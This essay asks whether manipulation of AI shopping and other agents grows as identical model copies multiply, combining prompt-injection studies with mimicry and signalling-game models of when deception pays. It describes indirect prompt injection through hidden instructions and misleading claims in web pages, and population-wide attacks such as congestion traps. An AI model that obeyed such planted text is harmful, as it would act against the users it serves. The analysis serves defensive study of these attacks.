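# Will manipulation of AI agents grow as more identical copies are deployed?

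## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is a program that reads outside content and takes actions for a user, such as comparing products, sorting email, booking travel or writing code. It runs on an AI model, which is a trained neural network. Many agents are in use, but they run on a fairly small number of models. Anyone who writes a web page or an email that an agent will read can try to mislead it, and a text that misleads one agent may well mislead others that run on the same model. The question is whether this kind of manipulation grows as more identical agents are deployed. Part of the answer comes from computer security and part from biology, where researchers have studied mimicry since the 1860s and have found that deceivers often do worse as they become common.

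Suppose a seller of headphones adds one sentence to a product page to make shopping agents prefer that pair, and a million copies of a single AI model read the page for a million customers. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such a sentence can influence a model's choice. They showed AI models two products matched on price, star rating and specifications, added a one-line sales claim to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven AI models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, as the reference. Six kinds of wording looked equally strong at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, an agent is about as likely to recommend headphones with the claim at $121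 as an otherwise identical pair without it at $100.

A sales claim can be true. Buecheler and colleagues point out that a best-seller claim carries information, so an agent that gives it weight is not necessarily making a mistake. The problem arises when a seller with no customers makes the same claim.

Rewording a product's description does not always increase its sales to AI agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite product descriptions on a mock shopping site, using competitors' sales data. A single rewrite raised the product's market share significantly in only a quarter of the experiments, though the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which AI model did the buying.

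### What copies share

A copy is one running instance of an AI model. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training. Copies may differ in their instructions, tools, memory of earlier sessions and current request.

Identical weights and similar circumstances can produce surprisingly similar behavior. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their new code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because their backgrounds will differ and they won't all run on its model, Claude. It still expects them to vary much less than people in the same situation.

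Copies can also become different as they work, because an AI model picks its words partly at random and each copy builds on its own earlier words. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let an AI model reason for a while, branched it into separate instances, and compared their probability judgments. The judgments changed enough during reasoning that Smolin and Wilder think it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to an individual copy rather than to the model as a whole.

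How the copies behave depends heavily on what they read. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes groups of four copies that each had to make a random choice, at odds of one in three, without communicating. When each prompt contained a private random number, copies of two of the AI models behaved almost like independent choosers. When the prompts instead contained the labels 1 to 4, copies of an AI model called Sol took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, depending on the label. A seller's page is an input that every copy shares, while the customers' requests are private. Nobody tried to deceive the copies in the experiment, so it doesn't show how much a million different requests would vary their responses to one misleading page.

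### Indirect prompt injection

Besides making a sales claim, the seller can hide an order in the page. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no direct access to an AI system writes text that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. The definition comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. His example is a job applicant who hides a command in a CV that an AI model will score.

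The weakness comes from the design of AI models. A model receives its user's request and the outside page as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing marks which parts of that text are instructions and which are only material to work with. Developers can lower the risk by training a model to favor genuine instructions, but David C doubts that anyone will remove the weakness entirely.

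In practice, the line between a hidden order and ordinary persuasion is blurry. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists play on office staff, and that one 2025 attack on ChatGPT worked half the time in testing. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found that explicit instructions worked best against AI search engines, but that wildly exaggerated claims were enough to make an agent choose one software plugin over another. Hidden instructions on a fictitious camera's page raised its recommendation rate on Microsoft's Bing from 34% to 59%, slightly above the rates for real cameras from established brands. Those systems are two years old, so the numbers may no longer hold, but the incentive to manipulate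 AI recommendations remains.

### Deceiver, honest original, receiver

Mimicry usually involves three parties: an honest original, a deceiver that copies some feature of it, and a receiver who has reason to respond to the original. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) defines a trait as deceptive if its function is to partially copy the original and so cause the same state in the receiver that the original would, but with false content. The copy only has to be good enough to fool that receiver's senses.

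In the shopping case, the deceiver is the seller with the misleading page, and the receiver is the agent. If the trick is a false best-seller claim, the honest original is the true best-seller claims on other pages. If the trick is a hidden instruction, the honest original is a genuine instruction from the user or from the company that runs the agent.

Two kinds of mimicry from biology matter here. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species copies a defended one. For example, predators avoid nonvenomous snakes that have the colored rings of the venomous coral snake. In aggressive mimicry, the deceiver exploits the receiver of its signal. The classic example is predatory *Photuris* fireflies, whose females answer the flashes of males of other species and eat the males that come. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* gives the general form, in which the deceiver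 falsely signals a benefit to the receiver.

A manipulative web page is closer to aggressive mimicry, because the seller wants the agent to approach and act, whereas a harmless snake with coral-snake rings wants to be left alone. The consequences of being fooled also differ. A hawk that avoids a harmless snake misses a meal, but a male firefly that responds to the wrong flash dies. He can't ignore all flashes, because most of his chances to mate arrive that way. Similarly, a shopping agent that ignored everything sellers wrote would shop poorly.

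A lure need not be made for a particular victim. Marshall and Hill (2009), in *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid*, found that the katydid, an aggressive mimic, attracts male cicadas by imitating the clicks females make in reply to their songs. It attracts even species it has never encountered, apparently by exploiting features that many such songs share. Whether a text made for one AI model works on others in the same way is an experimental question.

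The analogy to mimicry has a limit, because some tricks don't imitate anything. *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?*, a study of a sundew with yellow-green traps, distinguishes mimicry from the exploitation of a quirk in the victim's senses. Such a quirk exists whether or not there is an honest original to imitate. AI models have quirks too. Allouah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 strongly favored products in the first column of a page, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the middle two columns. A deceiver who exploits such a quirk has no honest original to outnumber, so the biological results about mimics becoming too common may not apply.

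### Number, uniformity and frequency

"More identical agents" can refer to three changes that should be considered separately. There may be more receivers (number), the receivers may be more alike (uniformity), or a larger share of the signals they meet may be false (frequency). For the fireflies, number is how many males are flying, uniformity is how similarly they respond to a given flash, and frequency is the share of answering flashes that come from predators.

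Uniformity is easy to confuse with the number of agents. Suppose a misleading sentence has a one in ten chance of working on any given AI model, and that when it works, it works on every copy. If a million agents all run on one model, the seller has a 10% chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none, for an average of 100,000 fooled. If the agents are instead divided equally among ten models with unrelated weaknesses, the average is still 100,000, but the seller fools at least some agents about 65% of the time and almost never fools them all. Uniformity therefore doesn't change the average result of an untested attempt, but it makes the outcome all-or-nothing, which helps a deceiver who can test sentences in private and publish only one that works.

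Agents can also err together without sharing weights. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, splits the variance of an agent's errors into a part shared within a family of AI models (σ_a²), a part shared by all agents because they see the same environment (σ_p²), and an individual part (σ_ξ²). The errors of two agents from different families have correlation σ_p² / (σ_a² + σ_p² + σ_ξ²). For two agents from the same family, the numerator also includes σ_a², so the correlation is higher. When every agent drew on the same pool of distracting commentary, the errors did not average out. A seller's page is also part of the shared environment and contributes to σ_p², so using a mixture of AI models would remove only part of the problem.

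*Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) describes how a mimic's advantage depends on the ratio of mimics to honest originals. As that ratio rises, each mimic gains less, a classic effect that biologists call negative frequency dependence. In a well-known experiment with starlings, almost all the edible mealworms that looked like bitter ones survived while they were rare, but a smaller share survived as they became more common.

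Doubling the number of shopping agents, or moving them all onto one AI model, does not change that ratio. For the biological effect to restrain sellers, a larger or more uniform audience must first attract more deceivers, their claims must become a noticeable share of what agents read, and the agents (or the people who build them) must then become less trusting. Any of these steps could fail. A shopping agent may see thousands of honest product claims for each false one, in which case deceivers could multiply many times over before distrust helped the agent more than it hurt.

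### Four things that could grow

"Manipulation grows" could mean an increase in attempts, the success rate, total successful deceptions, or the deceiver's payoff. An attempt is one encounter between a copy and a misleading text, so if a million copies read the same misleading page, that counts as a million attempts. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the copy does what the deceiver wants. Total successful deceptions are the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. The payoff is what a deceiver earns from successes, minus costs.

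These do not have to rise or fall together. In the invented cases below, a seller earns $1 from each success, and a misleading page costs $50 to produce, or $300 if carefully tailored.

| Situation | Sellers | Attempts | Success rate | Total successes | Payoff per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | $150 |
| Many more copies, somewhat warier | 10 | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | $450 |
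| More sellers join in | 100 | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 | $50 |
| Agents distrust nearly everything | 100 | 200,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | −$40 |
| A few sellers tailor their pages | 2 | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | $200 |

In the second row, deceptions more than double and deceiving becomes three times as profitable, even though the success rate falls to a quarter of its old value. Users and developers might mistake that lower rate for progress. When more sellers join in, total harm reaches its peak while each seller's profit shrinks. The tailored pages have the highest success rate in the table but tie for the fewest victims. A report that "attacks are up" could describe several of these situations.

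### What one might expect

One view is that manipulation will grow more or less without limit. Writing a manipulative page takes the same work whether ten copies read it or ten million, so each new copy increases the potential gain for no extra work. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, adds that the similarity of current AI models makes large groups of agents more fragile, because they are likely to respond to the same signal in the same way. The paper also describes attacks on whole populations of agents as a more theoretical danger than attacks on single agents.

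Others would expect deception to limit itself, as it often does among animals. Experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, which varied how many of four competing pages carried an attack, give this some support. As more pages attacked, all of them lost recommendations, and Claude 3 Opus often declined to recommend anything. But a seller still did better by attacking than by holding back, however many others attacked. The incentive to attack remained even as the payoff fell, so self-limitation in one of the four quantities does not guarantee it in the others.

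A third possibility is that the outcome depends mostly on how receivers respond. The algebra of trust and deception leads to the same conclusion. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a database command, peaked around 2010 by David C's account and is now rare, because years of break-ins led developers to adopt safer defaults. But that attack had a clean technical fix, and he sees none for prompt injection. Weak responses may also achieve little. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025), a game-theoretic analysis, concludes that merely capping the success rate of attacks does not meaningfully reduce the incentive to manipulate.

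Shared weights give defenders one advantage, because a developer can change every copy at once. When Google replaced a preview of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference flipped from listings in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row. Nobody had designed that change as a defense, but any seller who had tuned a listing to the old preference would have had to start again.

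## Signalling models of how deceivers fare when they become common

An agent that cannot tell a true claim from a false one can still work out whether claims of that kind are worth acting on. Suppose a shopping agent's customer gains b when the agent acts on a true best-seller claim and loses d when it acts on a false one, and a share m of all such claims are false. If ignoring a claim brings neither gain nor loss, acting on claims pays on average when

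(1 − m)b > md

Solving for m gives the trust threshold, m* = b/(b + d). The customer gains on average from trusting signals only if deceivers send less than this share of them. If a false claim harms the customer nine times as much as a true one helps (b = 1, d = 9), the threshold is 10%.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a hawk's life is worth 99 meals, and avoiding a harmless snake means missing one meal, the hawk should keep avoiding snakes with coral-snake rings until 99% of them are harmless. This fits a remark in *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) that signals can persist without being honest even on average.

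AI agents may face the opposite stakes. An agent that only recommends headphones costs its user a few dollars when a page fools it, but one that can spend money or delete files can do far more damage. With b = 1 and d = 99, the threshold falls to 1%. All of this assumes a receiver that adjusts well to the signals around it. Real receivers may adjust slowly or never, and the rest of the calculation depends on which of these they do.

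### How many copies make deception pay

Suppose N copies are in use and each visits any given page v times a month on average. A deceiver earns g from each success, and a deceptive page costs c a month to run. The acceptance rate, a, is the share of encounters in which a copy acts on the claim. A deceptive page then brings in Nvag a month, for a profit of Nvag − c.

If the copies act on every claim they read (a = 1), a deceptive page breaks even at N = c/(vg) copies. For a page that costs $10 a month (c), gains $5 per success (g), and gets one visit a month for every thousand copies (v = 0.001), that threshold is 2,000 copies. With fewer copies, the page loses money even if every agent that visits it is deceived.

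Above it, more sellers join in. Assume that anyone can set up a deceptive page, which economists call free entry, and that the agents, or the people who build them, adjust how much they trust. While fewer than 10% of claims are false, agents do best to act on all of them, so every deceptive page makes money and the number of such pages grows. Past 10%, trusting stops paying and agents reject more claims, which drives deceivers out. These pressures balance only when false claims stand at m* and one more deceptive page would exactly break even. Setting Nvag equal to c gives

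a = c/(Nvg)

This is a mixed equilibrium, in which honest and deceptive signals coexist and receivers trust them only some of the time. With the numbers above, the acceptance rate is 10% at 20,000 copies and 1% at 200,000. Each deceptive page gets c/g = 2 successes a month, regardless of the number of copies.

To see the totals, suppose 900 honest pages carry the same claim. Deceptive pages then number 100.

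| Copies | Attempts a month | Acceptance rate | Total successes a month | Profit per deceptive page | True claims rejected a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | 50% | 200 | $0 | 1,800 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | $0 | 16,200 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | $0 | 178,200 |

Attempts rise fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, but successful deceptions don't rise at all. Adaptive receivers cap deception in this sense, but they do it by ignoring honest signals along with false ones. In every row the agents act on 1,800 true claims that gain 1 each and 200 false ones that lose 9 each, for a net gain of zero. They would do as well if they ignored all best-seller claims. At 200,000 copies, customers gain nothing on balance from true claims that would have been worth 180,000 to them. Anyone who measured the problem by counting successful attacks would miss nearly all of the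 harm.

These figures are illustrative and use standard assumptions from economics and game theory, with invented prices. They are also based on the assumptions that every copy is equally easy to fool and that agents have no detector for false claims. They exclude the fixed cost of developing an attack and don't cover several types of target.

Oddly, the formula implies that cheaper deception produces fewer victims. If the cost of running a deceptive page falls from $10 to $1, the acceptance rate at 20,000 copies falls from 10% to 1%, and total successes fall from 200 a month to 20. The agents have to become so wary that even a $1 page only breaks even, and customers lose almost all the benefit of the true claims. Multiplying the number of copies by ten has the same effect on trust as dividing the deceiver's costs by ten.

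Total successes also depend on how many honest pages deceivers can hide among. If the 900 honest pages became 9,000, there would be room for 1,000 deceptive ones and 2,000 successes a month, even with the same number of copies. So if more agents attract more honest sellers, they will indirectly increase deceptions.

Only a deceiver who is indifferent about joining makes zero profit. Each deceptive page earns $10 a month at equilibrium, so a seller who can run one for $2 keeps $8. A skilled minority could therefore profit steadily from deceiving agents even when newcomers cannot.

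A developer who controls every copy can set one acceptance rate for all of them, which separate animals cannot do. At 200,000 copies, it could hold the rate at 0.9%, slightly below the equilibrium rate of 1%. Every deceptive page that costs $10 to run would then lose money, and those deceivers would leave. The agents would accept 1,620 true claims a month and no false ones, which is better than a net gain of zero but still less than 1% of what the claims could be worth. The low rate is also hard to sustain, because once the false claims have gone, each user would be better off with an agent that trusted more. If the developer allowed this, the deceivers would return.

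### When receivers do not adapt

If the copies instead keep accepting everything, a stays at 1 and successes per deceptive page rise in proportion to N, from 2 a month at 2,000 copies to 20 at 20,000 and 200 at 200,000. Monthly profit per page rises from zero to $90 and then $990. Loss of trust does not limit how many sellers join in.

The limit in this case is the agents' reading time. With 1,000 pages and v = 0.001, each copy reads one page a month. If that rate stays fixed as pages are added, deceptive pages multiply until the average page gets only two visits a month. With 20,000 copies, that happens at 10,000 pages, of which 9,100 are deceptive. With 200,000 copies, it happens at 100,000 pages, of which 99% are deceptive. Successful deceptions then number about 18,000 a month in the first case and 198,000 in the second, compared with 200 with adaptive receivers.

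An intermediate defense lowers the acceptance rate to a fixed level and keeps it there. Holding the rate at 10% raises the entry threshold from 2,000 copies to 20,000, but profits still grow with N above that threshold. This may help explain the earlier finding from the study of attacks on AI search engines that merely capping the success rate does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate.

AI agents are close to the frozen case if left alone, because a copy's weights do not change when it makes a bad purchase. Developers can retrain the AI model, marketplaces can remove pages, and users can stop delegating their shopping, but they all need to notice the deception first. A customer who pays 20% too much for headphones because of one sentence on a product page will probably never find out. The signalling model predicts the most growth for deceptions of this kind, which are small, profitable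 and invisible to the people who could respond.

### Partial honesty in published games

Biologists arrived at mixed equilibria while trying to explain why animals sometimes bluff. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, devised by the biologist John Maynard Smith, a chick is either hungry or well fed, and its parent must decide whether to feed it without knowing which. Begging does the chick some harm. If the harm is small, a well-fed chick also gains by begging, so begging can no longer be fully honest. Scientific American's *Hunger Game* describes how Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger found an outcome in which begging remains informative because hungry chicks always beg and well-fed chicks only sometimes do. In this outcome, parents never feed a silent chick and only sometimes feed a begging one.

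Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, call this a hybrid equilibrium. The parent's response rate follows from the same reasoning as the agents' acceptance rate. A well-fed chick is indifferent between begging and silence when its chance of being fed, multiplied by its gain from the food, equals the cost of begging, so the response rate is the cost divided by the gain. (The gain is net of the harm to its parent, since the two share genes.) A deceptive page that copies visit Nv times a month can gain Nvg, so the agents' acceptance rate is again c/(Nvg).

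An equilibrium may exist without any population ever reaching it. Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which full honesty was stable and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any populations reached full honesty. When they did the same for versions that allowed the hybrid equilibrium, populations reached it far more often. It evolved most readily when signalling reduced the signaller's payoff by a small but not tiny amount. As that reduction approaches zero, the hybrid equilibrium moves toward a state in which the parent never responds, and partial communication becomes hard to establish.

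That last result suggests a risk with large numbers of copies. Raising N lowers the equilibrium acceptance rate, just as cutting the cost does, so with enough copies the mixed equilibrium is almost indistinguishable from ignoring every claim. If trust collapses at that point, it might not recover. Kane and Zollman's game has no equivalent of N, though, so this is an extrapolation.

Random events do not seem to destroy partial honesty. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2025) simulated individual animals with chance built in, and found that populations could reach hybrid equilibria and stay there over a range of signal costs. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* found a similar pattern in an economic game in which workers use education to signal their ability to employers. Full honesty was unlikely to emerge, while partly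 informative mixtures mattered a good deal to how the population changed. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (Johnstone and Grafen, 1993) had already concluded that perfect honesty would almost never occur.

People behave similarly in at least one laboratory experiment. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports that partly informative communication developed when Rubin and colleagues had participants with conflicting interests play a signalling game. Animals are harder to test. Blue-footed booby parents sometimes ignore a begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it. This could be partial distrust, but a biologist who studies them told Scientific American that the parents might just be waiting for the food to digest.

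Some researchers dispute that mixtures of honesty and cheating evolve. The argument has centered on a game in which two animals, each weak or strong, compete for a resource. Each can give a free signal that it is weak or strong before deciding whether to attack or flee. A cheat is a weak animal that signals that it is strong. Szalai and Számadó found many stable mixtures of honest animals and cheats in 2009. Helgesen and colleagues later allowed more strategies, changed the payoffs and found no stable mixtures. They concluded that no working model of such a mixture existed.

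Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, changed the disputed assumptions one at a time. With the full set of strategies and his critics' payoffs, cheating mixtures became less common but still evolved. The starting population mattered more, as did the range of values for the prize and the costs of fighting, of which his critics had tried only 12 combinations. When he started with a random mixture of all 36 strategies, the usual outcome was no signalling, and honest signalling declined as much as cheating. When he started with only eight strategies, honest and mixed outcomes were both common. Signalling disappeared almost entirely only when he combined all of his critics' assumptions.

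This is a good defense of the claim that mixed equilibria can evolve, but it is little evidence of how often they do. Számadó sampled the parts of his earlier range where signalling had already appeared, and took the eight starting strategies from his own earlier work. He argues that random starts are unrealistic because signals usually grow out of cues that already carry information. This seems right for AI agents, which don't begin with random responses to sales claims. In the headphone experiment, AI models strongly favored products that carried a sales claim, so deceivers meet receivers that already trust such claims.

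### Balances that cycle

The equilibrium acceptance rate may be an average that populations move around without ever settling at it. In the hybrid equilibrium, when more well-fed chicks beg, parents respond less, which makes begging less worthwhile. False signals then become rarer, and parents respond more again. Kane and Zollman show that populations using only the strategies of the hybrid equilibrium cycle around it in closed loops.

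*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) shows the same loop in a simpler game. A sender tosses a coin and reports the result to a receiver, who either believes the report or bets on the opposite. The sender wins if the receiver gets it wrong. Suppose 60% of senders are liars and 60% of receivers are believers. Liars increase because most receivers believe them, and believers decline because most reports are false. Once believers fall below half, telling the truth misleads more receivers than lying does, so liars decline too. When liars drop below half, believers are right more often than not, so their share recovers, and eventually the population returns to where it started. In a very large population this cycle repeats forever, and the size of the swings depends on the starting point. Over a full cycle, the average shares of liars and believers are both exactly one half.

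Unlike in the shopping case, the trust threshold in the coin game is 50% whatever the stakes, because a receiver who disbelieves a report bets on the opposite instead of walking away. In the version with a six-sided die, a receiver who disbelieves a report still has five possibilities to guess among. *Lying on networks* (2020) finds that when lies benefit the liar and harm those who believe them, the only equilibrium has one sender in six telling the truth, so a report is no more accurate than a blind guess. In both games, lying spreads until reports are worthless to receivers, just as best-seller claims ended up worth nothing on average to the shopping agents.

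Cycles make it hard to identify a trend in attack statistics. The success rate of attacks might double in a year because deceivers are gaining a lasting advantage, or because agents are in the trusting phase of a cycle. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data covering more than one full cycle.

In a finite population, Vieira and Fontanari's loops don't last. Players copy more successful players in the same role, and chance fluctuations eventually leave each role with a single strategy. The role that adapts more slowly usually wins, because the faster role gets stuck on one strategy first and the slower one then settles on whatever beats it. This result depends on strategies never coming back once they have died out. A seller can go back to lying whenever lying is profitable, so it doesn't follow that slow-moving developers have an advantage over quick attackers.

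In *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020) let new strategies appear by mutation and still found cycles. In their simulations, predators begin by attacking everything. Predators and toxic prey then arrive at a shared warning signal, which benefits both. Harmless prey evolve the same signal and are protected without being toxic, so predators that heed it miss more and more meals. Eventually a mutant predator ignores the signal, eats better than its rivals, and leaves more offspring. The signal loses its meaning, and the cycle starts again. How many mimics the signal could survive depended on how much predators still gained from heeding it, which is also what sets m*.

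Harmless prey kept the advantage when predators avoided a wide range of signals, because they could easily stay within it. If the range was narrow, predators could shift it away from the harmless prey. An agent that trusts anything resembling a best-seller claim is like a predator with a wide range. Casey and colleagues compare the chase to counterfeiting, which central banks counter by changing the markings on banknotes from time to time.

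Copies of one AI model might go through unusually sharp cycles of trust and deception. Számadó points out that a mixed equilibrium can arise because a fixed share of individuals always cheat or because every individual cheats some of the time. Likewise, a 10% acceptance rate requires either that some copies accept a claim and others don't, or that each copy accepts it at random. Identical copies reading the same page may do neither reliably, as in the earlier experiment on random choice. If an update makes every copy reject best-seller claims at once, deceivers have no one left to deceive and leave, the claims become accurate again, and a later version may learn to trust them. This is a conjecture, but it follows naturally when players with shared weights enter a game that already tends to cycle.

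### What else the receiver could do

The basic rule applies when ignoring a signal is worth nothing. In practice, a receiver that ignores a signal does something else with its time, and the value of that alternative changes the threshold.

Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, simulated predators that learned from eating toxic prey and their harmless mimics, gradually forgot, and weighed such prey against the other food available. When other food was scarce, adding mimics increased attacks on the toxic species. When it was plentiful, adding mimics did the toxic species no harm, even if the mimics were very tasty, because a predator with enough other food has no reason to risk eating anything that might be toxic.

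A rough calculation with their values, 0.2 for the toxic prey and 0.8 for a tasty mimic, shows why. A predator that knew the exact mixture would start attacking when the average value of the lookalikes exceeded that of its other food. If the other food is worth 0.4, the predator starts attacking once about a third of the lookalikes are mimics. If it is worth 0.7, the share must reach about 83%, and if it is worth 0.8 or more, the predator never attacks. Good alternative food therefore protects the mimics from the effects of becoming common.

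For a lure the effect is reversed, because acting on the signal means approaching. If ignoring a seller's claim is still worth t to the customer, perhaps because the agent can consult independent reviews, the threshold becomes (b − t)/(b + d). With b = 1, d = 9 and t = 0.5, it falls from 10% to 5%. An agent with other good sources of information should stop relying on sellers' claims sooner, and loses less by doing so.

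The simulation also raises a doubt about the basic rule that only the ratio of false to honest signals matters. Honma and colleagues found that the risk to both prey species depended on the absolute number of toxic prey, not on their number relative to the mimics. Forgetting presumably contributes to this, since a predator that rarely meets toxic prey gets few reminders. An AI agent that keeps no memory between sessions gets no reminders unless someone builds them into its training or instructions.

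### What keeps signals honest

Many animal signals are reliable, even though deception seems to pay readily. For decades the standard explanation was the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. On this view, a peacock's tail is a believable sign of strength because only a strong male can bear the burden. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to prove the idea, and the principle became the textbook explanation.

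Számadó and colleagues argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle, the idea that signals are honest because they are costly. They think Grafen misinterpreted his own model, in which weak males don't exaggerate because exaggerating would cost them more than they would gain, regardless of what signalling costs honest males. Later models show that honest signals can be stable even when they cost nothing. They add that decades of fieldwork have produced no unambiguous evidence for the principle. Many signals are both honest and costly, but this could easily be a coincidence. Chick begging, once a leading example, turns out to have little cost in most bird species.

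Their replacement is a theory of trade-offs. Every signaller trades one thing for another, such as survival for mating success, and the terms of the trade differ between individuals. Signals are honest when those who would have to bluff would lose more than they gained by it, and dishonest when they wouldn't. On a news page of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Zachar suggests asking what a signaller would have to give up to fake the signal, instead of how costly the signal is.

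Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, concede much of this in *Honest signalling made simple*. They agree that the handicap principle is false as a universal law and that the potential cost of deceiving keeps signals honest, but they want to keep the handicap as one mechanism among several. They argue that whether honest signallers bear a high cost or none depends on how steeply costs rise as a signal becomes exaggerated, so costly and free signals are two ends of one scale. They also construct cases in which signalling stays honest even though honest signallers get a worse ratio of benefits to costs than would-be cheats. This counts against simple versions of the trade-off idea, in which honest signallers must be the more efficient ones. The remaining dispute is mostly about how common costly honesty is in nature, and Számadó and colleagues have the stronger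 case so far, because the search for handicaps has found little.

The broken pattern of spots on a paper wasp's face is an honest signal of how well it fights, even though the pattern probably takes very few resources to produce. Weak wasps with a strong wasp's face suffer more attacks from other wasps, a penalty that honest wasps avoid.

Another drawback of demanding costly signals from everyone is that the cost needed to guarantee honesty can be so high that signallers and receivers would both be better off without the signal, as Bergstrom and colleagues showed in 1997. Cost may not be the most useful factor to study, either. In the *Shibboleth* simulations of mimicry, how well individuals recognized dishonest signals predicted the outcome better than the cost of signalling did.

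Under the trade-off account, the effort of writing a best-seller claim on a web page cannot separate honest sellers from liars, because the claim takes one line whether it is true or false. A fee on every page wouldn't separate them either, since both would pay it. A penalty that only liars face could, but its effect depends on whether it grows with the number of customers misled. If deceptive pages face fines that average $1,000 a month each, the entry threshold rises from 2,000 copies to 202,000, and a large enough population of agents will eventually pass it. If a deceiver instead expects to pay back $6 for each customer it misleads, it loses a dollar on each success, and deception is unprofitable at any number of copies. Refunds and lasting damage to a seller's reputation can work this way, provided that customers discover they were misled and can find the seller afterwards.

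## Economic models of when a uniform population is worth attacking

Before a deceiver can run a misleading page, someone has to find a text that works. The calculations so far left out that effort and treated all agents as alike. These omissions are connected because an attacker can reuse a finished attack on every copy that shares the weakness, so whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how many such copies there are. Computer security researchers argued about this long before AI agents existed, mostly in connection with Microsoft Windows.

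### The monoculture argument

A monoculture is a population whose members have the same weaknesses because they share a design or an origin. The best-known case against monoculture in computing is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven security specialists warned that nearly all personal computers ran Windows and so had the same flaws. Geer later wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that they had invented nothing, and that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably been the first to use the word, in 1997.

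Geer and colleagues argue that a backup computer protects against random faults, which rarely strike two machines at once, but not against an attack that can reach both, because the backup has the same flaw. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread quickly through Windows machines because they "did not have to guess much" about their next target. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to cap any one operating system at half of the computers in a critical industry.

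The paper supports this with examples of worms but no comparison, so it doesn't show how much less a mixed population would have suffered. It also doesn't model what attackers spend or earn. It does estimate how fast the danger grows. Computing power on the internet was doubling about every ten months, so if a constant fraction of computers is open to misuse, the power available to attackers doubles just as fast. This estimate depends entirely on the fraction staying constant, and receivers that adapt would change it. The Nimda worm, one of the paper's own examples, is also evidence against the cap. It could get in through any of five separate flaws, and an attacker who can bundle five attacks for one system can presumably bundle attacks for several systems.

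Microsoft later made its copies of Windows less alike. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, and Geer spoke of "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). But Rik Farrow, who edited the magazine ;login:, wrote in its *Musings* (2012) that the protections Microsoft had added since Vista, including scrambling, had done little to curb malicious software.

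Researchers have since applied the argument to AI agents, with little new evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on a few AI models may share failures and security holes, but does not measure how often this happens. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents built on different AI models may still fail together, because developers use similar designs and training methods and overlapping training data.

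Franklin and colleagues describe another danger, which they call a congestion trap. An attacker sends out one signal, such as a fabricated news headline, and many similar trading agents try to sell the same stock at once. The harm could grow faster than the number of agents, since each sale worsens the price for the others. They support the idea with game theory and with studies of simpler learning programs, which tend to crowd onto the same rewarding resource until it is no longer worth having. Franklin has said that every type of trap in the paper has a documented proof of concept, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* reports, though a proof of concept does not establish that an attack is profitable. The paper itself calls one of its population-wide traps, in which the attacker scatters an attack across several sources, "currently more hypothetical".

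### Splitting the population

Suppose an attack costs C to develop and is tried once on each of N copies. As before, a is the acceptance rate and g is the deceiver's gain from each success. The attack earns N × a × g. The figures below are illustrative and ignore running costs.

With a million copies (N), an acceptance rate (a) of 1% and a gain (g) of $5 per fooled copy, the attack fools 10,000 copies and earns $50,000. If it cost $20,000 to develop (C), the attacker profits by $30,000. The attack breaks even at C/(ag) = 400,000 copies. This assumes that a stays at 1% as copies multiply. With adaptive receivers, as in the earlier entry calculation, a falls as N rises and the attacker's earnings stop growing.

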